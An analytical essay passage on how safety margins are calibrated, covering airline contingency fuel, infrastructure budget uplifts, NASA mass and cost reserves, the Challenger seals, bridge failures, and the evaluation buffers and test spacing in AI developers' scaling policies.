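The statistical method's weak point is that it relies on the rarest flights. A daily service produces about 730 records in two years, so the 99 per cent level depends on the seven or so worst flights. Kang and Hansen (2017), in *Quantile Regression Based Estimation of Statistical Contingency Fuel*, say that limitations in how airlines estimate these amounts have restricted the use of the estimates. They propose quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile directly from the characteristics of each flight.

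### The fuel that dispatchers add

At US airlines, dispatchers plan each flight and help decide how much fuel to load. Hao, Hansen and Ryerson (2016), in *Fueling for contingencies*, found that dispatchers add fuel at their own discretion when flight times are less predictable. For each extra minute of standard deviation in flight time, the aircraft carried about one more minute of contingency fuel. The added weight makes the aircraft burn more fuel. Hao and colleagues estimate that eliminating the variability would save US domestic airlines $120 million to $452 million a year.

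A related Berkeley thesis, *Quantifying the Impact of Flight Predictability on Strategic and Operational Airline Decisions*, used flight-level data from one major airline and got slightly lower figures of 0.95 minutes of contingency fuel per minute of standard deviation and $88 million to $345 million a year. Including fuel for alternate airports nearly doubles the effect, to 1.85 minutes.

The thesis estimates that unpredictability accounts for 6.4 minutes of contingency fuel on the average flight, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 7 minutes in flight time. The European 5 per cent margin would provide only 6 minutes on a two-hour flight. This comparison makes the fixed margin look worse than it is, because some of the variation comes from winds that the fuel plan already allows for, but it suggests why dispatchers might not want to rely on a percentage.

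The thesis also found that when airlines use the same flight records to set timetables, they largely ignore the very longest flights, because padding every schedule to cover them would be expensive and an underestimate results in a late arrival. The extremes matter a great deal for fuel, so two margins calibrated from the same data can differ widely and both be reasonable.

Dispatchers probably add more fuel than the records justify. The University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, in *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?*, counts contingency fuel above the 99 per cent level as unnecessary, along with fuel for alternate airports that the rules don't require. *Landing on empty*, a study of US airlines, attributes about 1 per cent of an average flight's fuel consumption to carrying unnecessary contingency fuel. Whether fuel above the 99 per cent level is unnecessary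 depends on what happens to the one flight in a hundred that needs it, and a dispatcher who has dealt with a few diversions may think it is worth carrying. Still, dispatchers' additions increase when flight times vary more, while a fixed percentage of trip fuel doesn't account for that variation.

### Budgets and reference class forecasting

Budgets for large public works have a worse problem than fuel plans because their errors are mostly underestimates. A 2002 review for the UK Treasury found that 50 large public projects had cost on average 38 per cent more than estimated. The customary 10 per cent contingency would have covered about a quarter of the average overrun.

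*Reference class forecasting* replaces the customary percentage with one taken from the records of past projects. The forecaster finds similar completed projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and ranks the overruns. The sponsor then decides what chance of overrun to accept and adds the matching percentage, called an *uplift*, to the estimate. Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, Cures* plots the uplift as a curve against the accepted chance of overrun.

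The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI produced such curves for the UK Department for Transport in 2004:

| Accepted chance of overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 30% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

A railway estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £140 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £168 million to reduce the chance of an overrun to one in ten. A fixed margin of 15 per cent would be about right for a typical road but would leave most railways over budget. Rail has the largest typical overrun in the table. Bridges and tunnels typically overrun by less, but their overruns vary so much that a cautious sponsor has to add even more than for rail.

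More elaborate calculation does not seem to remove the need for an uplift. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a later review for the UK government, concludes that conventional methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, have tended to get the median or most likely cost right but have still led to large overruns. This would happen if the methods underestimated costs in the bad cases.

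The bias has two main explanations. Planners may be sincerely optimistic, or they may deliberately understate costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg thought reference class forecasting had little potential where politics was the main cause. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work the method is based on, thought it would help in both cases if an independent body did the checking, because the uplift comes from past results and does not depend on the planner's honesty.

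### Did British overruns fall?

Britain made the method compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 British transport projects that each cost over $100 million and were approved after that date and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the Treasury's earlier review.

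Part of the fall comes from how Park measured overruns. The budgets included contingency, so adding an uplift reduces the measured overrun even if the project costs as much as before. An uplift of 31 per cent would reduce an overrun of 38 per cent to 5 per cent. The standard uplift for roads, at an even chance of staying within budget, is only 15 per cent, which would leave an overrun of 20 per cent. But 35 of the 39 projects were roads, which usually overrun by less than other public works, while the Treasury's 50 projects were a mixture. The uplift and the difference between the samples could together explain most of the fall, without any improvement in how engineers estimate or build.

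The sample also leaves out projects that governments cancelled or had not finished. Projects that run badly over budget often run late too, so they were more likely to be still under construction in 2019. Crossrail, a London railway that opened in 2022, years late and billions of pounds over budget, is missing for that reason. Park also counted only cost increases that came after a project was fully designed, although much of the increase happens earlier.

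For a comparison over the same years, Park used 68 American projects whose sponsors had estimated costs by Monte Carlo simulation:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Projects that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 40 points | 27 points |

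The American budgets were meant to be more cautious than the British ones, yet projects exceeded them more often. With 68 projects, a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be chance. Britain's better-than-promised result might be chance, since 24 projects stayed within budget and an even chance would give 19 or 20, give or take about three. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of caution, the gap in average overruns was statistically significant for all projects but narrowly missed the usual threshold for roads alone.

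I think this is good evidence that basing the uplift on past overruns can produce a budget that is right about as often as intended. It is much weaker evidence that the method made projects cheaper. The method also did not make them more predictable, since British results varied more than American ones. One British project cost 176 per cent more than its budget. If overruns followed a bell curve with the British average and spread, an overrun that large would occur about once in 100,000 projects, but Park found this one among 39.

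### Spacecraft mass and cost

Spacecraft designers hold a reserve of mass as well as money, because a satellite that becomes too heavy for its rocket needs a bigger rocket. They usually start the design with a reserve of 30 per cent. In *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*, Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008) compared this reserve with the mass growth on ten NASA missions, which averaged 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 19 points. If growth follows a bell curve, about three missions in four would exceed the reserve, and limiting that to one in ten would require a reserve of about 67 per cent.

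A single percentage also fits some parts of a spacecraft much better than others:

| Part | Average mass growth | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments | 67% | 33% to 155% |
| Structure and mechanisms | 60% | 7% to 142% |
| Temperature control | 60% | −11% to 220% |
| Propulsion | 17% | −69% to 69% |
| Communications | 6% | −43% to 76% |

The instruments' mass growth exceeded a 30 per cent reserve on every mission, while the average communications system barely needed a reserve. Elliott (2013), in *Probabilistic Mass Growth Uncertainties*, used NASA's historical database to show that uncertainty about mass growth shrinks as the estimate matures, so a calibrated reserve can be smaller later in the design.

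Cost reserves did worse on the same ten missions. Development cost grew by 76 per cent beyond the budget with reserves and by 113 per cent beyond the budget without reserves, which implies reserves of roughly 20 per cent. In *Using Historical NASA Cost and Schedule Growth to Set Future Program and Project Reserve Guidelines*, an earlier study of 40 missions, Bitten, Emmons and Freaner found average growth of 27 per cent beyond reserves and a median of 16 per cent. Freaner and colleagues suggest that the averages differ partly because the earlier study included cheaper missions from the 1990s, and partly because it used budget data instead of the projects' own costs.

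Bitten and colleagues then tried to use the record to recommend a reserve. Missions that could postpone their launch had typically held a reserve of about 19 per cent and overrun by another 33 per cent, which suggested a reserve of over 50 per cent. They hoped this was wrong, because it would mean that NASA could not predict a mission's cost with any certainty. They therefore excluded every mission whose cost had grown by more than 40 per cent, assuming its original plan was unrealistic, and arrived at a total reserve of 33 per cent.

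That exclusion removed 14 of the 32 missions with flexible launch dates. It would be reasonable if managers could recognise an unrealistic plan at the start, but the managers of those 14 missions apparently did not. A reserve calibrated only on well-planned missions is too small for a manager who doesn't yet know whether their own mission is well planned.

### Whether people spend a reserve because it is there

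A common objection to generous reserves is that people spend them. Graham Winch, whose book on construction management Park cites, argues that money is more likely to be spent if it is already in the budget. If so, a larger margin would raise the project's cost but barely change the risk of an overrun.

The NASA record seems at first to support him. Bitten and colleagues found no relationship between the size of a mission's reserve and the size of its overrun across 18 missions with reserves of 10 to 30 per cent. The National Academies' *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) lists the same finding. If reserves simply absorbed problems, missions with larger reserves should have had smaller overruns.

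But the test is weak. The largest and smallest reserves were only 20 percentage points apart, while cost growth in the full set of 40 missions ranged from −21 to 150 per cent. Even if every extra dollar of reserve prevented a dollar of overrun, the effect would be hard to see among 18 missions. Managers may also have given larger reserves to missions they thought riskiest.

Two of the NASA missions, the asteroid probe NEAR and the Advanced Composition Explorer, returned money to the agency, and the median British project in Park's sample finished about 5 per cent below a budget that included its uplift. Nobody knows whether those projects would have cost less with smaller budgets.

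A fixed deadline seems to restrain spending more than a small reserve does. Eight of the 40 missions had to launch within a short period, usually because of the positions of the planets. They held about the same reserves as the others, 17 per cent compared with 19, but their costs grew only 4.5 per cent beyond those reserves, compared with 33 per cent for the other missions. However, two of the eight failed completely, compared with one of the other 32. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence, but teams with no time to spare may have saved money on work that would have prevented a failure.

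Bitten and colleagues recommend dividing control of the reserve. The project manager would hold 19 per cent for ordinary problems, and a more senior office would hold another 14 per cent and release it only under strict criteria. This would make it harder to spend money on unnecessary improvements. They did not compare missions with and without divided reserves, so the recommendation rests on judgement. A report on the Advanced Composition Explorer warned against withholding too much, because a developer without the means to solve a problem may waste effort meeting one constraint, such as a mass limit, and sacrifice another, such as the schedule.

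It is just as unsettled when reserves should be released. NASA's guidelines typically start with a reserve of 30 per cent and let it shrink as a share of the remaining cost. Freaner and colleagues found that most cost growth appeared only after the critical design review, at which engineers approve the detailed design. That might justify holding back more money for the later stages. But if the problems began earlier and managers noticed them late, it would be better to spend the reserve sooner, when the problems were cheaper to fix. The Mars Pathfinder team reviewed its remaining costs every month and released reserves as needed, which at least avoids deciding the whole schedule in advance.

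### When the next case is unlike the past ones

A calibrated margin depends on the past cases resembling the next one. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester have collected records of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). A forecaster planning a railway tunnel could use all of them, but most would be nothing like the tunnel. Using only the closest matches would leave too few cases to learn much about rare overruns. The choice can change the uplift considerably, and a sponsor who wants a low budget has a reason to prefer past projects with small overruns.

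Sometimes the project changes after the first estimate. NASA's STEREO mission, a pair of satellites for observing the Sun, was planned at 211 kg per satellite and launched at 630 kg. The early estimate was $299 million, including a 20 per cent reserve, and the final cost was $551 million. Freaner and colleagues gave a cost model the specifications of the satellites as launched, and it predicted the final cost accurately. The estimating method was sound, but the early estimate was for a much lighter spacecraft than the one NASA built.

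They also tested whether past growth could have given a better warning. With a later design and the customary range for mass, the model gave a 19 per cent chance of exceeding $551 million. With the ranges from the ten missions, the chance rose to 42 per cent. The improvement is probably overstated, because STEREO was one of the ten missions and a fair test would have excluded it.

A margin based on past records can also become outdated because people respond to it. Park warns that planners who expect an uplift may submit more optimistic estimates, which would make last decade's uplift too small for this decade's projects. Bitten and colleagues saw something similar in NASA's Discovery programme, where teams compete for funding under a cost limit. The early missions kept close to their budgets, but later ones overran by more, perhaps because increasingly optimistic proposals were winning.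 Regular recalibration would help, but each correction would come too late for the projects that showed it was needed.

The fuel rules apply a fixed margin to unfamiliar cases. An airline opening a new route has no data on how actual fuel use differs from planned use, so it carries a set percentage or a set number of minutes of extra fuel until it has enough. AI developers also lack data, because their record of past assessments is short. The fixed percentage is a reasonable starting point for the airline because thousands of flights on other routes show roughly how large the errors will be. Records from ten spacecraft are a much weaker guide to the errors on an eleventh, particularly if it carries an instrument that nobody has built before.

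## Accident inquiries: margins misread and margins reduced

NASA had flown the Space Shuttle only 24 times before *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. A presidential commission questioned the people who had approved the flight, and their testimony describes in unusual detail how managers reasoned about a margin they believed they had.

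### The shuttle seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, with putty to keep the hot gas away from them. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the official report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings.

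An early warning came from a test of the factor of safety. In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel was strong enough, which confirmed its margin. But the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch (1.3 mm), although the engineers had calculated that pressure would close it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol didn't think the gap would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed.

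On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 53 thousandths of an inch off a primary O-ring. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 90 thousandths. NASA accepted the erosion and kept flying because a ring with 95 thousandths removed had sealed in the laboratory. Rings also sealed in tests with 125 thousandths cut away.

People then calculated the margin in several ways:

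| Damage a ring could survive | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A cut nearly as deep as the ring's radius | A third of the radius, the erosion on a cold flight in January 1985 | 3 |
| 125 thousandths of an inch | 53 thousandths, the worst erosion found in a joint between segments | 2.4 |
| 95 thousandths | 90 thousandths, the worst erosion predicted | 1.06 |

Officials called the first ratio "a safety factor of three". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, described the second to the commission as "a factor of two and a half". A questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on the third, a margin of about 5 per cent. Only the third resembles an ordinary factor of safety, because it divides by the worst case expected, while the other two divide by damage that had already occurred.

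The prediction failed in April 1985, when a primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the predicted maximum of 90. Mulloy explained that the model applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one never had. Even a fixed margin of 1.5 on the prediction would have allowed for only 135 thousandths.

### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, called the "safety factor of three" a strange use of the term and wrote that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred." He compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge, designed to bear three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks the beam a third of the way through, the bridge is still standing, but the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

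Suppose engineers calculate that two beams will carry 100 tonnes undamaged and break at 300. The first carries 100 tonnes undamaged, as calculated, which gives some reason to trust the 300-tonne figure. The second cracks at 100 tonnes. Two thirds of its metal is intact, but the calculation was wrong, so nobody can rely on the 300-tonne figure for that beam. To work out how much it can still carry, the engineers need to know why it cracked and how fast the crack will grow.

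The calculated erosion for the shuttle's rings was originally zero, so a margin of three times that amount would have allowed no erosion. Officials worked out the factor of three afterwards from the damage; designers had not provided it as a margin in advance.

Thiokol tried to explain the damage, and its tests on cut rings were evidence of spare capacity. Feynman objected that nobody knew how much of it the next flight would use. The erosion model was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the points lay at twice the fitted value. If errors that large are two standard deviations from the fit, the lognormal formula gives about a 1 in 1,300 chance that erosion will be more than three times the prediction. If they are only one standard deviation from it, the chance is about 1 in 18. Neither figure accounts for the strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the putty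 and was unpredictable.

NASA's own tests were also making the holes in the putty more common. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the rings, and the air could blow through the putty. When they raised the pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leakage at those joints rose from 12 to 56 per cent. At 200 pounds it reached 88 per cent. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives (1986) also describes a dramatic increase in the holes after the test procedure changed. The early flights were therefore a poor guide to later ones, even though the rings were the same.

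### A margin against the wrong danger

The evening before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The seals were rubber rings that had to follow the metal as the joint opened, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

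*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes the private discussion Thiokol's managers and engineers held after leaving the conference call. The managers were reassured because rings had sealed with 125 thousandths of an inch cut away. But by Mulloy's account, the tests on damaged rings were done at ordinary temperatures. They showed that a warm ring could still seal after losing a lot of rubber, but not that a cold ring would move in time. The crew at Christchurch made a similar mistake when they relied on a dry-runway margin.

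Some evidence favoured launching. Rings had held pressure in two tests at 30°F, although the apparatus did not reproduce the joint. On another flight, soot had leaked past a ring at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the link between cold and leaks. Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's objection despite protests from at least two engineers.

Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, told the commission that he was used to proving that the motor was ready to fly but had slipped into trying to prove that it would fail, which he could not do. Feynman remarked during the hearings that five of the seals did not fail even on that launch. The supposed margin was only one influence on the decision. The commission also blamed poor communication, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers had objected.

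### How a factor of two disappeared

Feynman found a similar loss of margin in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have adopted a rule from the FAA that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time an engine would be allowed to run in service. For the turbine blades in one fuel pump, that factor of two disappeared in stages:

1. NASA began to test individual parts instead of whole engines, because it replaced important parts so often.
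2. Cracks appeared in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set 1,375 seconds as the limit for all of them. Half of that time, about 690 seconds, would have preserved the factor of two.
3. Defenders of the limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that was 1,900, so 1,375 seemed cautious. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.
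4. Officials then stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade. By that definition, no engine had failed.

The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, and later tests found cracks at 1,150. Feynman accepted that inspecting the blades between flights might be safe enough, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and no blade had broken off. But the rule no longer provided the margin its name implied. A change in the meaning of "failure" is much harder to notice than spending from a project's reserve, which shows up in the accounts.

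### Bridges that became lighter

Bridge designers can also reduce a margin without realising it. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents. They identified five episodes in which an accepted kind of bridge suddenly failed: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and two steel box-girder bridges in 1970. Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that had hardly mattered in earlier bridges became decisive as the design grew larger or more slender.

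The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this description best. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so the engineer John Roebling stiffened his with trusses and diagonal cables. These worked so well that later designers forgot the danger and left them out. The span at Tacoma Narrows was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. Its deck weighed under 9 tonnes per metre, compared with about 46 for the George Washington Bridge. The bridge began to swing in a wind of 42 miles an hour and collapsed.

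Investigators found that the bridge's design had followed accepted practice, which treated the wind as a steady push. A larger safety factor against a steady push does not stop a deck from oscillating. The rules for the fin of flight 587 had the same weakness. Sibly and Walker noted that several other suspension bridges had already moved in the wind, so designers could have known about the danger.

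In *American Scientist* (2004), the engineer and historian Henry Petroski used the study to argue that success makes engineers stretch a design too far. At the Dee Bridge, iron ties reinforced cast-iron beams over a span of almost 100 feet. The government's inspector disliked this type of bridge but virtually admitted that he had approved this one because so many others were standing. According to Brady, the ties that engineers thought of as reserve strength squeezed and bent the beams, so the supposed margin contributed to the collapse.

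### Does the pattern hold?

The other cases fit less well. INSDAG, an Indian steel-industry institute, attributes the Dee collapse to a very low factor of safety. If so, a larger ordinary margin might have prevented it. The Tay Bridge had no spans longer than engineers of the time were used to. Its designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, and the head of the inquiry also criticised its construction and maintenance. A royal commission blamed the Quebec collapse on disorganised design and supervision. In *Learning from history*, Firth calls the box girders of 1970 "relatively new technology", which is hard to reconcile with complacency after long success.

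The failures were also about 30 years apart, and Petroski had suggested in the 1990s that another was due around 2000. He thought a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from towers to the deck, was the most likely to fail. None did, and he instead proposed that the pattern continued with two footbridges, one in Paris and one in London, which closed soon after opening because they swayed but did not fall down. An American road bridge collapsed in 2007, but he excluded it because some of its steel plates were simply too small. It is quite easy to find a 30-year cycle with that much freedom to choose which failures count. Sibly and Walker themselves had offered the interval only as a point for discussion.

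The footbridges are good evidence for the underlying mechanism, although the cycle looks doubtful. The bridges' designers had not allowed for the small sideways push of each step. When the decks began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. In Paris, 150 people had danced on the bridge to test it for vibration before it opened, but it still swayed on the first day.

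### What an inquiry leaves out

An inquiry can trace how false assurance arose, because investigators can question people and read their memos. But officials seldom investigate a structure that worked, so inquiries can't show how often margins fail. For example, a study of collapses would leave out the many cable-stayed bridges whose designers used longer spans, met unexpected vibrations and added dampers.

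On the night before Challenger's launch, shuttle managers mistakenly compared only the flights with damaged seals. They saw no pattern in the temperatures, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

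Feynman estimated the risk from a record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature solid-fuel rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so that rate implies a booster failure on about 1 in 25 flights. Even then, 24 successful flights in a row would happen more than a third of the time. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

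Feynman also studied the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, to see whether NASA's habits were any better there. He found the weakened rule about blades, which suggests that the problem extended beyond the boosters. Since the engines worked despite that weakened rule, finding a weakened margin after an accident does not prove that it was the cause.

### When spare capacity held

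Spare capacity has also saved people from unforeseen errors, as when Apollo 15 landed safely after losing one parachute. The Golden Gate Bridge carried its heaviest load in 1987, when pedestrians crowded onto it for its fiftieth anniversary. It sagged noticeably and swung sideways, but held.

In the most revealing case, a nozzle joint in April 1985, the primary ring never sealed, which the erosion model had not allowed for. The backup ring eroded by only 32 thousandths of an inch and held. Without it, NASA might have lost a shuttle nine months before Challenger. NASA then made the problem a formal constraint on launching, and Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He and his colleagues thought a leak check at too low a pressure had missed a bad ring, so they raised the test pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, said that such a large error in the nozzle analysis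 should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the joints between segments. NASA had officially accepted since 1982 that the backup rings in those joints might not seal.

The FAA deals with this problem in turbine blades by counting a crack as a failure even while the blade still works. If NASA had treated O-ring erosion the same way, it would have had to stop after the second flight and find the cause. That might have delayed the shuttle for months even though the ring had sealed.

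## Margins written into AI policies and proposals

An inspector who treats a cracked turbine blade as a failure acts on an early sign, while the blade still works. AI developers used the same idea in their first safety policies. They planned tests that a model would pass some time before it became dangerous, and planned to repeat them often enough that no model could become dangerous between rounds.

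Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security and safety measures, and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

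### How test spacing and a buffer work together

Anthropic planned to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months regardless. It designed its tests to "trigger at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about" and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model that barely triggered the tests would need about six times its effective compute to reach the real threshold.

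Suppose the real threshold lies at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396. The second test triggers, and the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous, which happens to be the same factor used for aircraft structures. With luckier timing, more of the buffer would be left.

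The factor of 1.5 had to allow for training that continued while staff ran the tests. If a training run progressing at a steady rate took 60 days to reach 396 units, it would reach 600 about a month later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets an ideal of about a month for a round of tests and the decision that follows. A round that took longer could therefore use up the remaining margin, even if the tests were accurate.

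If the tests understate ability, the alarm goes off late. Suppose a model needs three times as much effective compute to trigger them as the designers intended. The sixfold buffer is then really twofold, and whether the developer overshoots the threshold depends on when the tests happen to fall. If every timing is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, these are the chances that a model has already passed the threshold when the alarm first goes off:

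| How late the tests trigger | Tests every 2x | Tests every 4x | Tests every 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| At twice the intended compute | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| At three times | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| At four times | 42% | 71% | 77% |
| At six times | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table's three columns use the testing intervals that three developers chose. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further fine-tuning. Neither company specified the size of its buffer, so the table applies Anthropic's sixfold figure to all three. A developer that tests after every sixfold rise needs a buffer larger than sixfold to cover any error.

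Anthropic explained why its buffer had to be larger than the spacing between its tests, but not why it should be six rather than eight or twelve. It expected that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling, or a more cautious buffer.

### What the sixfold figure rested on

A developer can promise a sixfold buffer in effective compute only if it knows what a model would score with a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. To test whether a model could act independently, Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as adding a feature to web software, that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen 50 per cent to implement the safety buffer, but it gave no calculation linking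 that figure to a sixfold difference in effective compute.

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 level of independence itself as a 50 per cent success rate on those tasks. If the alarm and the threshold are set at the same score, there is no buffer between them. In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, an online discussion, one reader found the scheme unclear and had to guess whether the "yellow line" tests were meant to be set sixfold below the real "red line".

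Chance could also reduce the buffer. Anthropic counted one success in ten attempts as a pass because it thought a model with a 10 per cent success rate could easily be improved. But a model that succeeds on exactly 10 per cent of attempts passes a given task only 65 per cent of the time. With five such tasks and independent attempts, it reaches the required three passes 77 per cent of the time, so the tests would miss it almost one time in four.

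The policy set another fixed percentage for improvements after training. A model counted as ASL-3 if further work, such as fine-tuning or better prompts, would bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 per cent of the model's training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. This margin is measured in spending, but the threshold concerns what the model can do, and a cheap new technique could add a great deal to its abilities.

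If a test did trigger, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious, which it defined as a true buffer of more than sixfold. If it had been, and the model was not close to the next level, the company could write new tests and continue. This is sensible when a test is too cautious, but Anthropic would be reconsidering its margin after the alarm, while an expensive training run stood idle. NASA was in much the same position when it reconsidered what counted as a failed turbine blade. Anthropic did have to get its board's approval and publish the change first.

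### The buffer disappears

Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024, thirteen months after introducing it. According to the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it had reviewed its first year under the policy and found that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions." The company judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

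The version history in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two more general reasons: specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic dropped the 1 per cent allowance for the same reasons.

For those thirteen months, a reader of the policy could reasonably have believed that Anthropic's tests would give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level, but in at least one domain nobody had designed them to do that. This was false assurance as defined earlier, even if the models of the time were far from any threshold. The false assurance about the shuttle's seals came from a factor that NASA's officials worked out afterwards from damaged rings, whereas Anthropic set its factor in advance but had no reliable way to measure whether a test met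 it.

Anthropic's later policies kept the fourfold spacing and lengthened the time limit from three months to six. In place of the buffer, the 2025 text requires the company to show that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Staff must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, and informally forecast how test results will improve before the next round of testing. If they can't make the case, the company must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

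In principle, a duty to prove safety is a better margin than a fixed buffer, because it makes the developer act earlier when its evidence is weaker. A fixed buffer stays the same size however good or bad the tests are. Anthropic foresaw a long period in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but could not rule it out either, and would therefore adopt the stronger safeguards. The weakness is that the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the case for safety is good enough.

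The fourfold spacing also implied an unstated minimum buffer. If a model passes its tests today and the next full round comes at four times the effective compute, the threshold has to be more than a fourfold increase away, or the model could cross it before it is tested again. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it allowed the safety officer to limit further training of a model just below a threshold to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were in place.

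### From compute to the calendar

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the compute spacing as well. Anthropic's broader reason for the rewrite was that if one developer pauses and its competitors do not, the least careful companies set the pace. It would therefore no longer promise to meet every safety standard alone. Anthropic now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe, though it conceded that companies might disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

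Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, has two reporting rules, neither of which contains a safety multiplier. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

A time limit is a poor substitute for a compute limit if AI progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with an example in which effective compute normally rises ninefold a year. At that rate, it rises threefold in six months, which is within the old fourfold spacing. At double the pace, it rises 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, so between two reports it could exceed the old sixfold buffer. The separate analyses should catch some of these jumps, provided Anthropic recognises them.

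The other two developers also moved away from set multiples:

| Policy | When to test or report again | Buffer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x effective compute |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute, or a major breakthrough | No number |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | No number |
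| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | 4x effective compute, or 6 months | "Sufficiently far below" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A substantial advance in capability, among other triggers | Indicative scores for each test |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No set multiple | Alert levels for each test |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every 3–6 months | No number |

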